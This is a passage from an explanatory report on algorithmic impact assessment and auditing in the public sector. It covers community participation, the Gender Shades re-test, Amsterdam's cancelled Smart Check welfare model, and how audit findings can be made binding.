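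Then *The Guardian* put the story on its front page, and the public reacted fiercely. The city dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese mostly credit the newspaper with making the city act. The assessment seems to have helped by giving officials an acceptable alternative, though nobody can tell what they would have done without the article.

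The city consulted different people for the new project. Arias, of US Ignite, a nonprofit that advises the city, writes that two webinars in February 2025 were aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs. The city also ran a survey and an information table at a street festival. It says residents' comments led it to blur faces and pay more attention to bike lanes. Respondents accepted the use of AI only if people oversaw it, but under the plan for the finished system, nobody will check what the software detects. Some respondents also hoped the system would help with parking compliance, the original purpose and the one most likely to hurt people living in vehicles. A city that simply followed the majority of its survey respondents could return to that purpose.

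### Delay and early timing

Participation takes time, and delay can also harm people. If the benefits program corrected underpayments as well as finding fraud, each month of consultation would cost some families money. The lab's sessions are short, but almost all its pilots took far longer than expected. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes partners who lost their jobs partway through and a product that changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop.

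Young and Kneese reply that a slower project can be a benefit because officials have time to reconsider. This argument is more convincing when the system is risky than when people are waiting for it. Starting early is a better answer, since consultation can happen while officials are drafting the budget and contract. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide for city staff, recommends starting when officials first define the problem.

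The pilots give some support for starting early. Zuzi and Zenith already existed when participants questioned their purpose, and neither developer reconsidered it. San José was still testing and could change direction easily. Its staff also told the lab that an assessment held in public, or published sooner, could have answered some of the concerns raised in *The Guardian*. However, the three pilots had such different owners that they can't isolate the effect of timing, and press coverage affected only one of them.

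### Workers pool their pay data

Affected people can also investigate a system without being invited to. In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, was replacing a pay formula that its workers understood with one it didn't explain. The old formula paid $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value. Workers texted screenshots of their pay to a program that Dan Calacci, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had built with the labour group Coworker.org. The program could calculate what the old formula would have paid for each delivery made under the new one.

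More than 200 workers took part. Among those on the new formula, about 40% were earning at least 10% less than they would have under the old one, while the others earned about the same or slightly more. No single worker could have seen this, because every order is different and a week of low pay may be due to chance. The workers chose the question and held the evidence, which put them near the top of the scale of participation, but they had no power to make Shipt restore the old formula. Workers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to send screenshots, so the true share who lost money may be lower.

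The result also divided the workers. Returning to the old formula would have helped the 40% but cost some of their colleagues a little. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* lists among its pilots a similar worker-led project on "algorithmic wage discrimination", the use of software to pay people differently for similar work.

### Teachers in Hawai'i design auditing tools

*An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) gave campaigners plain-language help with identifying systems and their risks. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) went further and asked the people affected to design the tools themselves. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and their teachers increasingly use chatbots to prepare lessons. In March 2025 the researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators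 at two elementary schools, and gave each participant a $40 gift card.

The educators first discussed how they used AI and what worried them. The researchers then showed them real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook. Finally, participants sketched tools that would help them find problems. Half said they had personally come across bias when using AI for teaching. Their concerns about culture fell into five groups:

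- false information, such as a chatbot that mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Maui;
- shallow references, such as the pineapples, which many associate with plantations and colonisation;
- history told from a Western point of view;
- images of classrooms that left out the islands' ethnic diversity;
- Hawaiian culture shown as something from the past.

An outside auditor might well have caught the mixed-up stories, but the tools the educators wanted were harder to predict. One group wanted to trace both the source of a claim and who had taught its author, because a proverb can have several interpretations and people judge them by the teacher's lineage. A fact-checker that looked for a single right answer would fail here. Others wanted a display of the perspectives that an answer included and omitted, and a bright warning that students could use to report bias themselves.

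The educators often disagreed. Most found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. Participants in that workshop had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that an AI image had misrepresented, while a Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop said that newcomers would use such an image without questioning it. Averaging everyone's ratings could therefore obscure the judgement of those who know the culture best. Zhao and colleagues suggest sending doubtful outputs to experienced members of the community, but people would still have to agree on who counts as experienced. The workshops also split over who should run the tool. Participants in one favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school.

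These results are a design, not yet an audit, because the educators did not use the finished tool to test a chatbot. The researchers who led the workshops and coded the transcripts were outsiders to Hawaiian culture, though the wider team included two Native Hawaiians. Teachers spoke for students, who did not take part.

### Paying for people's time

Teachers would need to keep a library of trusted sources for the Hawai'i tool and review one another's reports. Many already work long hours, and chatbots were supposed to save them time. If they do this work unpaid, AI companies get free quality control. Some of the educators also feared that strangers would misuse material they put online, so the researchers propose that the community hold the data itself.

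One response is to pay participants. Data & Society's toolkit calls for two 90-minute sessions with each group, along with gift cards, a fee for each community organisation, interpreters and childcare. Paying 60 claimants €40 an hour, roughly the Hawai'i rate, to attend both sessions would cost the city €7,200, compared with the €50,000 fee in the earlier audit example. Interpreters, childcare and staff time would add to that. Payment makes it easier for poorer people to attend, but the toolkit bases its advice on experience, not on a comparison of who comes with and without pay. A gift card for one afternoon also doesn't pay people for continuing work on a tool that needs attention every week.

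### A participatory version of the European assessment

The rights assessment in the EU's AI Act doesn't require deployers to consult anyone, but the Act's preamble suggests involving stakeholders. *Proposing PaFRIA* turns that suggestion into a process that follows Article 27 and includes the people affected. Its designers revised the process repeatedly with deployers, affected users and experts. In doing so, they found six clusters of tensions, which they turned into principles for designing such an assessment.

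Deployers helped to shape the process, so it is more likely to fit their work than one written by campaigners alone. But a preamble isn't binding, and a city in a hurry could complete the six required elements and skip the participation. The European Commission could make that harder by adding questions to the final version of its template about whom the deployer consulted, what those people said and what changed as a result. A deployer that had consulted nobody would then have to say so in writing.

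### How common real influence is

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects from around the world. To qualify, a project had to document some way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. User testing alone didn't count. The catalogue shows where influence tends to occur among projects that document it. Because of how the projects were selected, it can't show what share of all AI projects give people real influence, and Mushkani warns against reading it that way.

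| Stage at which people took part | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

Many projects in the catalogue involved people at more than one stage. Early participation is feasible, since 65% of the projects involved people in defining the problem. Far fewer involved them in building the model, when developers make many of the choices about targets and data. The catalogue includes 39 community-led projects, 26 co-design projects and 22 participatory governance projects, but only six participatory audits and three cases of co-governance.

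Even these figures depend on what organisations chose to publish. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe. Mushkani gave 25 of the projects the lowest of three grades for evidence. A documented way for people to influence a project also doesn't prove that anyone's view prevailed, as the Zuzi workshops showed.

Giving participants a veto would ensure that their views count, but somebody has to choose who holds it. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare clients on its own welfare pilot. If the city in the benefits example gave a similar panel a final veto, a dozen people could block a program that most claimants wanted, or approve one that harmed a minority with no seat on the panel. The city could reduce this risk by instead letting the panel suspend the purchase until the elected council had debated the panel's objections in public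 and voted on whether to go ahead.

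## What happens after the findings

Even if an elected council approves the benefits program on condition that the city repairs its faults, someone has to make sure the repairs happen. Suppose an auditor has found that investigators wrongly pursued 22.5% of single-parent households and 1.7% of others. Six things can follow:

1. Publication: claimants, journalists and other cities can read the finding.
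2. Reply: the city states in writing whether it accepts the finding and what it will do.
3. Correction: the vendor changes the program, or the city changes how investigators use it.
4. Re-test: someone other than the vendor measures the gap again.
5. Redress: families already harmed get their money back, along with compensation for what the delay cost them.
6. Stopping: someone with authority switches the program off, temporarily or for good.

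The table shows how far four schemes provide for each step.

| Step | Canada's directive | EU AI Act, Article 27 | EU Digital Services Act | New York City's hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The final assessment | A summary, for most public authorities | The risk assessment, the audit and the company's response | A summary of the ratios |
| Reply | None to the public | None | The company responds to the auditor's recommendations | None |
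| Correction | Departments monitor outcomes | The deployer plans what to do if harm occurs | The company must reduce the risks it finds, but can decline recommendations | None |
| Re-test | Scheduled updates by the department | An update when something in the assessment changes | A yearly audit by an auditor the company picks | A yearly audit by an auditor the employer or vendor picks |
| Redress | Recourse against individual decisions | A complaints procedure that the deployer describes | Users can contest decisions about content | None beyond other laws |
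| Power to stop | Treasury Board approval, at Level IV only | None | None in the audit rules, though the Commission can fine | Only if the tool has no current audit |

None of the four has all six steps in a strong form, and schemes neglect redress most. Where redress exists, each person usually has to appeal separately, and a mother who doesn't know that a program ranked her claim has little reason to suspect that 900 other single-parent households had the same experience. An audit could spare them separate appeals, because the city's files identify every household it wrongly investigated. The city could write to all of them and pay what it owes without waiting for complaints. To do this, it must keep the individual records, because aggregate figures don't show which households it owes.

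Severe consequences for officials don't necessarily help the victims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, with the help of an algorithm that drew up risk profiles. The whole government resigned in 2021, but this did not pay off the families' debts.

### A public audit and its re-test

The clearest test of whether a public audit changes products comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. The study used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person's final skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three types as darker and the rest as lighter.

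Most of the products' errors were on darker-skinned women, although a company might have presented the overall accuracy of 88% to 94% as good enough for any customer. Poor photographs could not fully explain the pattern of errors. Among the South African politicians, whose pictures were of consistent quality, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, without company names, and published them with the names two months later. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

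| Company | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |

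All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and results improved most for the group that had the worst results. The two companies that the first audit left out had error rates for darker-skinned women close to the named companies' original rates.

This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also chose them deliberately, Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, so it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, since none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem.

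IBM also showed why a company's reply can't replace a re-test. It ran its own version of the audit, counting only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. That was about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found.

### Why a smaller error did not end the harm

The companies reduced the error the researchers had measured, on the same photographs. They didn't have the photo set, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild it, so they could have tuned their products to it. Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from matching a suspect's face to a database, and the US government's tests in 2019 still found large racial gaps in face matching.

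The repair also created problems for other people. To make its training data more varied, IBM collected photographs from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help build face recognition. And a product that recognises everyone equally well is a better surveillance tool, which residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods may not want at all.

In June 2020, during mass protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it. The audit probably contributed to these decisions, since civil rights groups had cited it in their campaigns, but so did the protests. All three decisions were voluntary, and the companies could reverse them.

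### Amsterdam tests a welfare model

Amsterdam's experience shows what can happen when a deployer looks for faults in its own system and can stop it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates public algorithms, studied the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their story is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

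More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to find more errors with fewer investigations. Its data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model that people can inspect, limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

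The first test used real applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| People the model wrongly flagged, as a share of | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
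| All applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The third measure gives the opposite result, as in the dispute over COMPAS. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which deployers seldom do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

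To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training based on whether the applicant's nationality was Western. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents.

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022, before the city had run its first bias test, the council asked it to end the project. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was "disproportionate", but the city continued the project.

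In 2023 Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

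Lighthouse Reports can explain the high number of investigations more easily than the reversed bias. Over half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the city had probably set the cut-off too low. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations.

Some of the project team wanted another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

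### Whether the assessment worked or came too late

The city set its tests in advance, published its plans, found that the model failed and dropped it after a few months of limited use. On one reading, this is what an assessment is for. The problem showed up only in the live pilot. In the test with old applications, the model had looked fair and 20% more accurate than the city's caseworkers, and the city would have adopted it if it had relied on that test.

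The other reading is that the city spent years and about €535,000 learning what benefit recipients had told it at the start. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said the city had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

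The complaint about cost is weaker than the complaint about timing. If the forecast savings had been realistic, the project would have paid for itself in under three months, so a trial was a reasonable gamble. Timing mattered more because no bias test could settle the Participation Council's main objection, which was that it was wrong to score every applicant when so few were dishonest. Elected politicians could have debated that objection in the spring of 2022, but they learned of the project in the month that the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that governments first ask whether to use AI at all.

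Cancelling the model didn't make the welfare office fair, because applications went back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias and has postponed it several times. The Participation Council had complained about discrimination by the welfare office before, so its members were not defending the old process. A full decision in 2022 would have had to consider the caseworkers as well as the model.

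The finding had an effect in Amsterdam because the team knew from the start that the city would cancel a biased model, and because one official had the authority to cancel it and would have to defend his choice in public. Groot Wassink later told the city council that other parties would have rightly criticised him if he had continued with a biased model. In Bovens's terms, the forum influenced him before it questioned him.

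The city did less well on publication and redress. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. But the entry still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do, and it leaves out the pilot results. A summary for Openresearch.amsterdam, *Slimme Check* (2024), describes the Participation Council's request to stop as "valuable input". The journalists don't report any redress for applicants whom the model wrongly sent to investigators.

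### Which audits get results

Many audits reach organisations that would rather not know the findings, unlike Amsterdam, where officials wanted to know whether their model was fair. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked at what followed from audits by academics, journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined prominent examples from the other fields. Academic audits often had no clear effect. Journalists had the most impact, and campaigners and lawyers acting for the people affected were also effective.

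Several of their examples ended with someone stopping a system:

- In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against cuts that an algorithm had made to benefits for people with developmental disabilities.
- The British government dropped an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams, and another for sorting visa applications, after legal campaigns by the nonprofit Foxglove.
- An algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients went out of use after an investigation by journalists.

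Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's timing and the type of auditor matter less than the auditor's aims. Successful audits tended to name a particular product and organisation, make specific demands, and reach people who could act on them. Most academic studies did not go beyond measurement. Only 14% of academic audits of products, models and algorithms used the word "accountability" in their abstracts. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes from this that auditors should state why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve, as well as how they will do it.

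The review can't show how often each kind of audit succeeds, because it covers well-known organisations outside universities, and an investigation that changes nothing seldom becomes well known. Journalists may also pick scandals that officials are already embarrassed about. But the examples suggest why a finding needs to reach someone with the power to act on it. The Idaho campaigners could take their findings to a judge, who could stop the cuts without the state's agreement.

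### When staff work for the record

A forum that judges whether an organisation has corrected a fault usually relies on the organisation's own records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the duty to keep such records changes the work itself. It builds on the computer scientist Philip Agre, who observed in the 1990s that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Managers divide a task into standard units, get staff to work in those units, and monitor the results. Anything that doesn't fit the units tends to go unnoticed.

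If the city must restore wrongly stopped payments within two days, for example, it must also record when the two days begin. Staff under pressure might wait until the payment is ready before recording that a family is innocent. The records would then show perfect compliance, and an auditor who relied on them would never examine the weeks the family waited.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive, one reason being that staff took documentation more seriously. But 23 said that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Employees may have good reason to resist, since 47% of respondents said their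 organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

The respondents came from an online survey platform and most had five years' experience or less, so these percentages may not hold for government departments. A single story about altered records doesn't show how common the practice is, but it does show that a re-test needs some evidence the organisation didn't prepare itself. In the benefits example, an auditor could ask a random sample of families for bank statements and compare the dates with the city's records.

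### Making a finding bind

A finding is much harder to ignore if a named person must act on it by a fixed date, and if a forum can refuse to let the system continue. The city's elected council could include all three in its approval of the benefits program. Suppose it approves the program for one year, on condition that investigators don't wrongly pursue any group at more than twice the rate of other claimants. The approval names the director of benefits as the person who must act on the findings, because if the department were responsible, each team could blame another. An independent auditor must repeat the test by 1 May using new claims, since Amsterdam's model passed when tested on old cases but failed on new ones. A council committee then has until 1 July to renew the approval or refuse it.

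The most important detail is what happens if nobody acts. If the program continues until somebody stops it, the city and the vendor benefit from each month of delay. An approval that lapses on 1 July gives them a strong reason to finish the repair and pay for the re-test by then. The contract could strengthen that incentive by ending the vendor's fees on the same day.

If an audit is late, automatic expiry could shut down a program that works well. A vendor could also use the approaching expiry date to press the committee for a quick renewal. The committee could allow one short extension, during which the city keeps paying every household under investigation. The committee also needs the same figures for whatever would replace the program. Without them, it might send claimants back to something worse.

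Suppose the re-test finds that investigators now wrongly pursue 4% of single-parent households and 1.6% of others. That is a great improvement on 22.5%, but the rate for single parents is still two and a half times that for everyone else, so the program fails the condition. The committee can refuse to renew the approval, in which case investigators would have to choose claims another way from 1 July. The city would still owe redress to the 900 single-parent households it wrongly pursued in the trial, whether or not the program returns.
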